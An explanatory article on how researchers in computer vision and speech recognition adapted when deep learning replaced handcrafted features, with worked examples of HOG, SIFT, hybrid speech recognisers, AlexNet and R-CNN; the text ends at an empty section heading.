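# How researchers in vision, speech and language adapted when deep learning replaced their methods

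## What was feature engineering, and what replaced it?

Feature engineering means designing and tuning the measurements that turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the sound wave of a spoken sentence, into something a learning algorithm can use. For decades, researchers in computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing spent much of their time on it. Between about 2009 and 2016, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to learn their own features from data, overtook methods these researchers had spent careers refining. From 2018, large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large text collections, also began to handle many of the tasks that language researchers had treated separately.

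A change like this, in which a field replaces its dominant methods, questions and standards of success, is called a paradigm change. During this one, some researchers retrained, some carried on as before, and some left the field. How they responded also interests AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend and may one day face a change of methods themselves.

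### The older pipeline

A typical vision system of the 2000s worked in two steps. First, a program computed handcrafted features, which are measurements of the raw data made using rules that a person designed. Then a classifier, a fairly simple learning algorithm that assigns inputs to categories, learned from labelled examples which feature values went with which category. Training changed the classifier but not the feature rules.

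*Histograms of Oriented Gradients*, a set of course notes by Tomasi (2020), describes such a system for finding pedestrians. The program slides a window 128 pixels tall and 64 wide across copies of the image at several scales. At each position it computes a list of numbers describing the window's contents, and the classifier uses that list to decide whether the window contains a pedestrian.

Most of the skill went into designing the features, the list of numbers given to the classifier. Raw pixels are a poor input for a simple classifier that detects people, because a different coat or a passing cloud can change nearly all of them. Good features keep the person's outline and discard clothing colours and shadows. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) called feature engineering "important but labor-intensive" and treated the need for it as a weakness of the learning algorithms of the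 day. They could not find the useful information in the data on their own, so researchers used their own ingenuity to make up for it.

### One image point, worked through

The feature in Tomasi's notes is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs introduced in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). HOG relies on the idea that the mix of edge directions in a small patch captures a good deal about shape, even without the exact position of each edge.

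Suppose a point's right-hand neighbour is brighter than its left-hand neighbour by 3, and the neighbour above is brighter than the one below by 4. These differences are the horizontal and vertical components of the gradient. The strength of the gradient is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its direction is the angle whose tangent is 4/3, about 53 degrees. HOG divides the range from 0 to 180 degrees into nine bins of 20 degrees each, so this point adds 5 to the 40 to 60 degree bin. The nine totals over all 64 points in a cell of 8 by 8 pixels are the cell's histogram.

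That is slightly simplified, because in the full rule each point splits its vote between the two bins with the nearest centres. The centres here are 50 and 70 degrees, so about 4.2 of the 5 goes to the 40 to 60 bin and 0.8 to the next one up. Without the split, a tiny change in the image could move a point's whole vote from one bin to the next. The program then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and divides each block by its overall strength, which makes the result less sensitive to contrast. For one window this gives 15 × 7 blocks × 4 cells × 9 bins = 3,780 numbers.

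Very little of this follows from mathematics. Once someone has decided to look at brightness differences, Pythagoras and the tangent supply the strength and the direction. A person chose everything else:

- to compare immediate neighbours, with no smoothing beforehand
- to treat opposite directions as the same, which is why the angles stop at 180 degrees
- to weight votes by strength, so that a sharp edge counts for more than a faint one
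- the nine bins, the 8-pixel cells and the four-cell blocks
- a cap of 0.2 on any single entry, so that one very strong edge cannot drown the rest

Felzenszwalb and colleagues instead kept opposite directions apart and averaged the overlapping copies of each cell's histogram, in a variant that Tomasi also describes. Tomasi thinks the better choice depends on the application, and he describes the evidence for HOG's way of normalising blocks as entirely empirical. Dalal and Triggs had varied each stage of the computation and measured the effect on detection. Much of feature engineering was optimisation by hand, in which researchers proposed a rule, ran the benchmark and kept what helped, so it could go only as fast as they worked.

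### Learning the features and the classifier together

A deep network learns its feature rule during training. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) defined deep learning as a procedure that discovers several levels of representation, with higher levels representing more abstract aspects of the data. The network takes in raw pixels, each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer below, and the last layer acts as the classifier. During training, the algorithm compares the final answer with the correct one and calculates how a small change to each parameter, or adjustable number, in every layer would alter the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In the older pipeline, training used the error to adjust only the classifier.

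LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that when a deep network is trained on images, its first layer typically responds to edges at particular orientations and places, the second to arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then to whole objects. So the first layer learns features close to the hand-designed ones Dalal and Triggs had started with.

The resemblance goes further than that. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, rewrote HOG itself as a convolutional network, the type of network that applies the same small filters all over an image. Their version has a filter for every 20 degrees of direction. Each filter measures how far the gradient points its way, and the binning step can be approximated by

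output = max(0, filter response − 0.94 × gradient strength),

where 0.94 is the cosine of 20 degrees. For the point above, the 60-degree filter responds with 4.96 and the 40-degree filter with 4.87. Subtracting 4.70 leaves about 0.27 and 0.17, and every other direction comes out at zero. Apart from the term for gradient strength, these are ordinary network components: a linear filter, then a cut-off at zero. Pooling votes into cells and normalising blocks also have standard counterparts.

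The two approaches differ mostly in how their numbers are set and how many there are. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that HOG's filters are far sparser and simpler than learned ones. The network AlexNet, whose error rate on a large image-classification test startled the vision community in 2012, has 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper). That is too many to choose by hand, and fitting them took 1.2 million labelled images. HOG needs no training data, which Tomasi counts as a possible advantage in some situations.

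Deep learning still required human design. Krizhevsky and his co-authors had to decide how many layers to use, and settled on five convolutional and three fully connected ones. But these choices concern the learning system, and someone who knows a great deal about the edges of pedestrians in images has no obvious advantage in making them.

None of the ingredients of deep learning was new in 2012. The University of Illinois' *Computer vision* lecture slides date backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, to 1986 and LeCun's digit-reading network to 1989. Most machine learning researchers knew of neural networks but thought them impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. Graphics processors made the computation practical.

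### Four changes, with dates

The same replacement happened at different times in different fields. The periods below are approximate, since old and new methods overlapped everywhere.

| Field | Period | Dominant before | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | about 2009–2012 | GMM-HMM: Gaussian mixture models score sounds, a hidden Markov model orders them | Neural networks that score the sounds |
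| Computer vision | from 2012 | Handcrafted features plus a trained classifier | Deep convolutional networks |
| Machine translation | about 2014–2016 | Statistical machine translation: probability tables estimated from parallel texts | A single neural network trained on whole sentence pairs |
| General language processing | from 2018 | A separate system for each task | LLMs, familiar to the public since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |

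In speech, vision and translation, the method changed but the problem stayed the same. In general language processing, the last row, many of the problems also merged into one, predicting the next word of a text, so a researcher who specialised in one of them could lose that speciality along with the method.

### What an established researcher knew

Established researchers, meaning those who had published in a field's main venues before its paradigm change, had more to lose than a set of formulas, because part of their expertise was knowledge of the data. Someone had to notice that the 2:1 pedestrian window is a compromise between a person seen from the front and one seen from the side in mid-stride. Translation researchers knew where to find parallel texts, such as the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which appear in both English and French.

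Researchers also had a stock of features and a sense of how each one fails. Tomasi describes a car detector built on HOG that reported a car where there plainly was none. A tool that reconstructs an image from its HOG values showed that the spot did look like a car once reduced to gradients. The fault therefore lay in the feature, and neither more training images nor a better classifier was the obvious cure. Diagnosing that takes experience with HOG in particular. Much of this knowledge was also built into software such as VLFeat, a library Vedaldi developed, which implements both HOG variants.

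Evaluation was another part of the work. In *Language Models*, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain that researchers in their field use "task" to mean a dataset together with a reproducible way of scoring systems on it. Building these tasks took its own skill. Researchers introduced BLEU, an automatic score for translations, in 2002 because human judging was slow, and the field has debated since then how well such scores match human judgement. Dalal and Triggs nearly solved the existing pedestrian dataset, so they built a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated people.

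Finally, established researchers had co-authors, some of whom could be attached to the same methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. On average they had been publishing for over a decade when deep learning arrived, long enough to have regular collaborators.

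Deep learning competed directly with the features researchers had designed by hand, but it affected their datasets and tests less, because neural networks still need both.

### What counts as adapting

People use "adapting" to mean at least three things, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. A researcher can apply a new method to the same problem, such as replacing HOG with a convolutional network for pedestrian detection. A researcher can also take up a new problem, with or without a new method. Or a researcher can change venue or employer, by sending papers to a different conference or joining a company.

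Measurements tend to blur different kinds of change. Bao and colleagues score persistence, the similarity of a researcher's new papers to their earlier ones, by comparing titles and abstracts. They point out that someone who applies deep learning to an old problem will register as having moved away from earlier work, so a low score could mean either that a researcher adopted a new method or that they dropped the problem altogether. Changes of venue can also distort the results. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and a researcher who moved there entirely would disappear from a count of ICML and NeurIPS papers despite having adapted thoroughly. Bao and colleagues reran their main model with ICLR papers included, and their conclusions held.

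Exit means no longer publishing in the field's venues, whether because of leaving research, changing field or doing unpublished work in industry. The term doesn't imply that a career succeeded or failed. It covers both someone who left academia to build speech recognisers for a company at several times the salary and someone who gave up after failing to get a grant.

Raw counts of exits also need careful interpretation. In Bao and colleagues' cohort, 1,398 researchers published at the two conferences in 2012, 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Some decline would have occurred even without the rise of neural networks, because one paper was enough to join the cohort and nobody could join after 2012. One-time authors, many of them presumably students, would have dropped out of the later counts anyway. The partial recovery to 841 by 2022 is harder to explain this way, and Bao and colleagues attribute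 it to the time and effort that adaptation takes.

### Why famous names mislead

Judging how researchers coped by looking at well-known ones introduces survivorship bias. The researchers people still remember from the older period are mostly those who adapted, or those who, like LeCun, had worked on neural networks all along and had little adapting to do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that eleven researchers who worked in these fields before deep learning are famous now, and ten of them switched to it. If 100 people switched and 100 did not, those who switched had a one in ten chance of fame, and those who stayed had a one in a hundred chance. If 1,000 people switched and 100 did not, the chance was one in a hundred for both groups. The list of eleven names is the same in both cases, so finding out whether switching helped requires a count of everyone who switched, including those now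 forgotten.

The Illinois slides give a sense of the kind of work that gets forgotten. They list a top ten of classical vision papers, but they also have pages headed "dead ends". These include aspect graphs, which catalogued the ways an object's outline changes with viewpoint. David Lowe appears on both lists, with a 1985 approach to recognition among the dead ends and SIFT, a very successful handcrafted feature, in the top ten. People remember Lowe for SIFT, but they don't think of researchers whose only entry was a dead end.

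Bao and colleagues could check who left because they began with everyone who had published, not just those who became known. Those who left had mostly been less productive, and a researcher one standard deviation above the average in earlier output had less than half the odds of leaving. Leavers were also somewhat more junior, and other scientists had cited their work less. How closely people had stuck to their own topics before 2013 did not predict leaving after controlling for the other factors. This is only limited evidence against the popular idea that a stubborn old guard died out, because we cannot tell from people's habits before the change who refused neural networks after it.

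Little is known about where the leavers went. The team tried to trace 40 of them through preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, but gave up because two-thirds of the name searches returned at least three different people.

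## How did speech recognition researchers take up neural networks?

Speech researchers took up neural networks by changing one part of a recogniser that already worked, the GMM-HMM, which paired Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) with a hidden Markov model (HMM). They used a neural network instead of the GMMs to score sounds, and kept most of the rest unchanged for years.

### How a GMM-HMM turns sound into words

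The recogniser first cuts a recording into frames, about a hundred a second, and describes each frame with a short list of numbers. Most systems used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), handcrafted features that summarise how a sound's energy varies with frequency. A common setup took thirteen of them and added how fast each was changing and how fast that rate was changing, which gave 39 numbers per frame.

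A pronunciation dictionary lists each word as a string of phones, or speech sounds. The HMM represents a phone as a chain of states, often three, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the model either stays in a state or moves on, each with some probability, so the same chain can fit a phone spoken slowly or quickly. The model is called hidden because the recogniser observes only the sounds and has to infer the states. A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours (the "t" in "stop" differs from the "t" in "top"), so large systems used a separate chain for each phone with each pair of left and right neighbours, then merged states that sounded alike.

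Each state has its own GMM, a weighted sum of bell curves that gives the probability of a frame when the speaker is in that state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for telephone speech with 9,304 merged states and 40 bell curves for each. Every bell curve needs 39 means, 39 variances and a weight, so the GMMs contain 9,304 × 40 × 79, or about 29.4 million, numbers.

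The remaining component is a language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words whatever the audio contains. By Bayes' rule, the most probable transcript is the one with the highest value of

p(sounds | words) × P(words).

A program called the decoder searches for the highest-scoring sequence of states, using a procedure that Bourlard and Morgan describe in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*. For each state at each frame, the decoder considers every state that could have come before. It multiplies each earlier state's best score so far by the probability of the move and by the GMM's score for the new frame, then keeps only the best result and a pointer to the state it came from. When the recording ends, the decoder starts from the best final score and follows the pointers back to read off the words.

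This approach assumes that a sound holds steady within a state and changes abruptly when the next state begins. Bourlard and Morgan call this assumption clearly wrong for natural speech but keep it because it makes powerful statistical techniques possible.

### What the hybrid system changed

GMMs are not well suited to speech. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula can describe them with a few numbers, but a GMM needs a very large number of bell curves. They expected speech to have a similar structure, because speakers produce it by varying a fairly small number of things. A neural network can fit such a shape. It can also take in a window of neighbouring frames, whereas the usual GMMs work badly with strongly correlated inputs.

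The difficulty is that a network trained as a classifier gives the wrong probability. The decoder needs p(sound | state), and the network supplies P(state | sound), which statisticians call the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × p(sound) / P(state)

The factor p(sound) is unknown, but at any given frame it is the same for every state. It therefore multiplies all competing paths equally and can't affect which of them wins. Dropping it leaves the scaled likelihood:

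p(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Here P(state), the prior, is the share of training frames that belong to the state.

Suppose the network gives a frame a posterior of 0.6 for state A, which accounts for 2% of the training frames, and 0.3 for state B, which accounts for 0.5%. Dividing each posterior by the state's share of the training frames gives A a score of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 and B a score of 0.3 / 0.005 = 60, so B scores higher even though its posterior is lower.

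The division stops the decoder from counting a state's frequency twice, because the HMM and the language model already give common states higher probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of moving into A is 0.5 and into B is 0.1. After the division, A leads by 30 × 0.5 = 15 to 60 × 0.1 = 6, or 2.5 to 1. With the raw posteriors, A would lead by 0.30 to 0.03, or 10 to 1. Hinton and colleagues report that the division has little effect on some tasks but can matter a good deal when the labels are very unbalanced, as in recordings with many frames of silence.

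Training such a network requires a state label for every frame, and at a hundred frames a second, labelling by hand is impractical. Researchers took the labels from an existing GMM-HMM. Given a recording and its transcript, the GMM-HMM assigns each frame to a state, a step called forced alignment. Researchers therefore usually built a good GMM-HMM before building a hybrid.

### Why the idea stalled in the 1990s

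In 1989 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan described a recogniser with a small neural network inside an HMM. It drew on earlier work by Bourlard and Wellekens showing that such networks approximate posterior probabilities. Bourlard was then at a Philips laboratory in Brussels, and Morgan was at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley.

Hybrids did well for their size. In their later overview, Bourlard and Morgan cite ABBOT, a hybrid from Cambridge University, which did slightly better than any other leading European system in a joint evaluation and needed about a tenth of the computing. Its model of the sounds had several hundred thousand parameters, while its competitors' models had millions. But they also conceded that the best pure HMM systems still beat the best hybrids on some tasks with plenty of training data.

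Training data kept growing, but Hinton and colleagues say neural networks were held back by the hardware and learning algorithms of the time, which could not cope with many hidden layers and large amounts of data. Networks with one hidden layer had too small an advantage over Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) to replace them. According to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), limits on computing power and training data severely slowed research on neural networks for speech. Early hybrid systems, which combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, also tended to predict context-independent phones instead of the thousands of context-dependent states that GMM systems used. Many speech researchers turned to other models, and neural networks were used mainly to provide extra features for GMMs.

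### From a small benchmark to telephone calls

In 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton worked, began collaborating with Li Deng and others at Microsoft Research. They tested networks with up to eight hidden layers on TIMIT, a data set small enough to allow many experiments. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that the networks did only slightly better than the best single system of the day, a model of speech dynamics that Deng had helped develop. But the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged the Microsoft researchers.

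Results on the TIMIT benchmark were too close to show whether neural networks were better than GMM-HMMs. In the comparison that Hinton and colleagues compiled, a well-trained GMM-HMM got 21.7% of phones wrong, a six-layer network with the usual MFCC inputs got 22.4% wrong, and an eight-layer network with less processed inputs got 20.7% wrong.

Larger tests gave clearer results. Dahl and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, moved to mobile voice searches. They trained the network to predict 761 context-dependent states, which worked clearly better than predicting phones (individual speech sounds) without regard to context. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations. On one of its test sets, the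 word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

The paper of 2012, which researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote jointly, put this beside the groups' other results:

| Test | Hours of training audio | GMM-HMM error | Hybrid error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, RT03S test set | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, Hub5'00 test set | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
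| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more audio) | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

These figures come from the teams that built the systems. The gains vary widely, from a third on telephone calls to about 7% on broadcast news, where IBM's older system was already highly tuned. Switchboard is the most convincing case because outsiders could run the same test. A GMM system needed 2,000 hours of audio, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over each recording to roughly match the hybrid, with an error rate of 18.6%.

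Hinton and colleagues also break the Switchboard gain into steps. A network with one hidden layer that saw one frame at a time had an error rate of 29.4%, higher than the GMMs'. Adding five frames of context on each side reduced it to 25.7%. Rearranging the same number of parameters into seven hidden layers reduced it to 19.6%, and relabelling the training frames with a better alignment reduced it to 18.6%. Removing the smallest weights, about two-thirds of the total, brought it to 18.5%.

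Depth produced the largest improvement. Pretraining, the method that had revived interest in deep networks, mattered much less. In pretraining, each layer learns to model the patterns in the layer below before the network sees any labels. On Switchboard it reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point. By 2012 its own developers thought most of the gain from deep networks came from using neighbouring frames and predicting the merged, context-dependent states. Those states came from the GMM-HMM tradition, and the hybrid design was over twenty years old.

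### Why few people lost their place at first

Little changed for researchers who worked on the decoder or the language model. Deng and colleagues observed that a network whose outputs correspond to the old HMM states leaves the decoding algorithm largely unchanged. Researchers chose this design partly because companies had invested heavily in decoder software and wanted to keep using it. In the Switchboard comparison, both systems used the same language model.

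Experience with GMMs also still had some value, because the old recogniser labelled the new one's training data. In the voice search experiments, the hybrid made fewer errors when the labelling system made fewer, for every kind of alignment the researchers tried. Older training methods carried over too. A criterion from 1986 that scores a whole sequence instead of one frame at a time reduced the network's errors by about a further 5% in relative terms.

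Groups reluctant to give up GMMs could use a neural network to compute the features and keep GMMs to model them. On 50 hours of broadcast news, this cut the error rate from 18.8% to 17.5%, the same improvement as the full hybrid.

The new system also created work that suited experienced engineers. A network uses nearly all its parameters on every frame. At first, a hybrid needed 1.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech, which was too slow for live use. Storing the weights with less precision and using fast processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

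Some specialists' work became less useful. Researchers had put a great deal of effort into making GMMs faster, keeping them from overfitting, and adjusting features for each speaker. In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) examined such techniques inside the hybrid. Correcting for the length of a speaker's vocal tract helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because deep networks learn a similar correction in their lower layers. Deng and colleagues found it "somewhat disappointing" that methods for adapting to individual speakers added so little. MFCCs, which researchers had designed to suit GMMs, also lost their main advantage because deep networks did better with plainer filter outputs.

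The change therefore probably displaced few people, because someone whose speciality lost value could still work on the rest of the system. This is an inference from what happened to the parts of a recogniser, and a count of speech researchers before and after the change would be better evidence. Bao and colleagues' cohort doesn't provide that count because it came from general machine learning conferences.

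### What end-to-end recognition removed

Researchers went on improving hybrids after 2012, and a system that combined recurrent and convolutional networks later reached an error rate of 8.0% on the Hub5'00 test, half the 2011 figure. GMMs also remained in use. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on disguising speakers' voices, used a hybrid built with Kaldi, a toolkit by Daniel Povey and colleagues. It notes that a GMM-HMM still usually supplies the alignment, although the network can be trained from scratch without one.

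End-to-end systems replaced this design with a single network trained to go from audio to written text. This removes the forced alignment, the merged states and the pronunciation dictionary, and in the simplest versions the separate language model. In the 1990s Bourlard and Morgan had kept the HMM because, they wrote, they knew of no principled way for a network alone to turn a sequence of sounds into a sequence of speech units. End-to-end training provided such methods, including connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments instead of choosing one in advance. By 2025 some recognisers used an LLM to write the transcript, with a speech network converting the audio into a form the LLM could process.

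The move to end-to-end systems was a bigger loss for established researchers than the arrival of hybrids between 2009 and 2012, because end-to-end systems don't need pronunciation dictionaries or state clusters. Hybrids still used both, so researchers who worked on those parts had barely noticed the earlier change.

### Four careers

Li Deng had the most obvious reason to resist neural networks, because he specialised in models of how a speaker's movements produce sound, which the Toronto networks only narrowly beat on TIMIT. He had become a professor at the University of Waterloo in 1989 and moved to Microsoft Research in 1999. He helped organise the 2009 workshop where the Toronto results appeared, and helped compare the two systems' errors. The network did worse on short vowels, which his own kind of model handled well, and better on most other sounds. Deng adopted the networks, but years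 later he was still arguing that deep learning should incorporate models of how people produce speech.

Brian Kingsbury came to deep networks from the hybrid tradition. The *Nelson Morgan* page on Neurotree, an online family tree of academic supervision, lists him among Morgan's graduate students at Berkeley, with the year 1998. He later worked at IBM, co-wrote the joint paper of 2012 and, with Deng and Hinton, organised the 2013 conference session on deep networks. As Morgan's student he presumably knew hybrids well, so adopting deep ones would have been a smaller change for him.

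Bourlard moved from Philips to IDIAP, a research institute in Martigny, Switzerland. He and Morgan kept working on hybrids through the years when the best GMM systems were ahead and hardware had not yet caught up with what hybrids needed.

Morgan also persisted before leaving the field. He led ICSI's speech group from 1988 to 2012, according to Benefunder's *How technology may help in aspects ranging from politics to speech processing*, a page seeking funds for his research. One of the projects on that page was to chart the trade-offs between feature engineering and deep learning in speech recognition, so he had not simply gone over to learned features. In 2016 he chaired Interspeech, the field's main conference, and his page in an archive of language research, *Nelson Morgan*, lists a 2018 paper on the dialogue in police traffic stops. After retiring from Berkeley, he turned to campaign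 reform, co-founded UpRise Campaigns and wrote a book about its goals, according to a profile by the Hamburg Alumni Foundation.

All four were unusually well placed to adapt, and none specialised in the techniques that lost their value. If Morgan has stopped publishing on speech, he counts as having left the field, although the recognisers that companies deployed after 2011 used the design he had been working on since 1989.

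## What happened to the vision researchers who designed features by hand?

Several leading vision groups switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet's success in 2012, and some were soon among the best at the new method. They did so even though the networks replaced the features, where vision researchers had put most of their skill. Speech researchers had been able to replace one part of a recogniser and keep the rest. Other vision researchers disappeared from the field's main contest, and it is unclear from its records whether they moved to other problems or left the field.

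### What the best systems did in 2011

Most systems that recognised objects in photographs started from HOG or from SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older, related method. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia developed SIFT and described it fully in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004).

HOG describes a whole window on a fixed grid, while SIFT first picks out points that a program can find again in another photograph of the same scene. To find them, it blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions. It keeps a point if the difference there is larger, or smaller, than at all 26 of its neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the next finer and next coarser ones. After discarding unstable points, it finds the main edge direction at each remaining one and measures all other directions relative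 to that, so turning the photograph barely changes the result. It then divides the area around each point into a grid of 4 × 4 squares and adds up the edge strengths in eight directions within each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

Lowe chose a 4 × 4 grid of histograms, each with eight directions, by experiment. A single histogram was very poor at telling points apart, and results improved with more detail up to that size. Beyond it, more detail could make matching worse because the description became more sensitive to small distortions.

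SIFT works well for recognizing a particular object, such as one book cover. A category such as "dog" is harder, because two dogs may have no patch in common. For categories, researchers used a bag of visual words. They grouped the SIFT descriptions from many training images into a few thousand typical patches, the "words", and described a new image by how many of its patches fell closest to each word. These counts leave out the positions of the patches. The spatial pyramid, which Svetlana Lazebnik and colleagues published in 2006, restores some of the layout by counting separately in smaller and smaller sections of the image.

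Florent Perronnin of Xerox Research Centre Europe and a colleague introduced Fisher vectors in 2007, which record more about an image than the counts in a bag of words. The method fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of bell curves that speech researchers used to score sounds, to the patch descriptions. For each bell curve, it stores how far the image's patches lie from the centre on average and how widely they spread. Suppose, to simplify, that each description is a single number and there are two words, centred at 2 and 8. One image has patches at 1, 1 and 9, and another has patches at 3, 3 and 7. A bag of words gives both images the same counts, two and one. Their Fisher vectors differ, because the first image's patches lie below the first centre and above the second, while the other image's patches do the reverse.

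For finding where an object is in a picture, the leading method was the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009) presented in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*. It matches one HOG template to the whole object and smaller templates to its parts. The score for a position is

whole-object match + for each part, the best value of (part match − penalty for being out of place).

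The penalty lets the program still recognize a cyclist who is leaning forward. The training images had boxes around whole objects but no labels for the parts, so training alternated between two steps. The program used its current templates to choose the best position for each part, then held those positions fixed while it improved the templates.

Researchers compared object detectors on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress on it between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to successful ones.

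### Doubts about neural networks and about ImageNet

Neural networks had a poor reputation in those years. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left its writer thinking they were a backwater. Researchers had some reason for this view, since networks had read handwritten digits well in the 1990s but had done badly on larger and more complicated images. Many people had moved to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two categories by the widest possible gap.

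In the same Princeton building, Fei-Fei Li's group was building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Her group first calculated that selecting and labelling the images would take more than 18 years. Hiring workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut that to two years.

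Cost was one objection to ImageNet. Many colleagues also doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that most people in the field were working on models, and that a focus on data was "fairly contrarian". When Li's group submitted ImageNet to a leading vision conference in 2009, the organisers accepted the paper but gave it a poster instead of a talk.

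Li's group then turned part of the collection into a yearly contest with 1,000 categories. Contestants could make five guesses for each image, and the top-5 error is the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, for a system that used SIFT, and 25.8% in 2011, for Perronnin's team. Eleven teams entered in the first year and only four in the second. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. They largely had been right about the methods then in use, since a much larger dataset had brought only modest gains.

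In her lecture slides for the University of Illinois, Lazebnik criticises her own field for always preferring methods that already did something interesting to more promising ones that could not yet deliver. She lists SIFT among the methods that vision researchers had "unaccountably ignored" at first, and mentions "bandwagon jumping and intellectual snobbery". But she doubts that any of this mattered, because a more open-minded field might not have moved much sooner without large datasets and fast processors.

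### The 2012 result and the argument over it

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% when they trained it on additional ImageNet images. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo group that used Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%, and the next three groups had errors of 27.0%, 27.1% and 29.6%.

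The four best handcrafted systems were within 3.4 points of each other, and AlexNet was almost ten points ahead of the best of them. That lead can't be due to chance, because the test set was so large that Russakovsky and colleagues put the uncertainty in each score at about half a point. The best handcrafted result was also slightly worse than the previous year's, although the categories had changed a little.

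Krizhevsky presented the work that October to a packed room at a conference in Florence. Yann LeCun, who had developed this type of network decades earlier, stood up and called the work "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", according to an account that Understanding AI repeats.

Others at the contest's workshop were less sure. Girshick and colleagues recall a vigorous debate, mainly about how far the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL. The doubters had good reason, since ImageNet's classification task only required naming an object, whereas a detector has to find every object in a scene and draw a box around each. PASCAL also had far too few labelled images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

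### How R-CNN settled it

Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik, all at Berkeley, answered the question with a detector they called R-CNN, for "regions with CNN features" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). It works in four steps:

1. An existing program, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The detector stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels and runs it through a network with AlexNet's design, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
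3. A separate linear SVM for each kind of object scores those numbers.
4. Where several high-scoring boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps only the best one.

The team got round the shortage of data by training the network on ImageNet first and then continuing the training on PASCAL's images, a step they called fine-tuning. The measure was mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding the objects and for ranking correct boxes above false alarms, averaged over all 20 kinds of object. On PASCAL's 2010 test set the results were:

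| System | What it used | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG templates | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam | Selective search, SIFT variants, bag of visual words | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | Part models combined with image segmentation | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | Selective search, network features | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with box correction | The same, plus a step that adjusts each box | 53.7% |

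The comparison with the Amsterdam system is the most informative because both systems used the same region proposals, so the difference in their results comes mainly from the features and the classifier applied to them. The Amsterdam feature vectors were also nearly a hundred times longer.

In an experiment on the 2007 test set, the team left the network exactly as ImageNet training had made it and trained only the SVMs on PASCAL. This scored 46.2%, compared with 33.7% for part models. Features learned for naming objects therefore carried over to finding them, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the score to 54.2%, and box correction raised it to 58.5%.

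The result was less decisive for segmentation, in which a system labels every pixel. R-CNN scored 47.9% on PASCAL's 2011 test, and a system that pooled handcrafted features scored 47.6%. R-CNN's developers called this a likely tie. They had not fine-tuned the network for segmentation.

### What the R-CNN team kept from the older tradition

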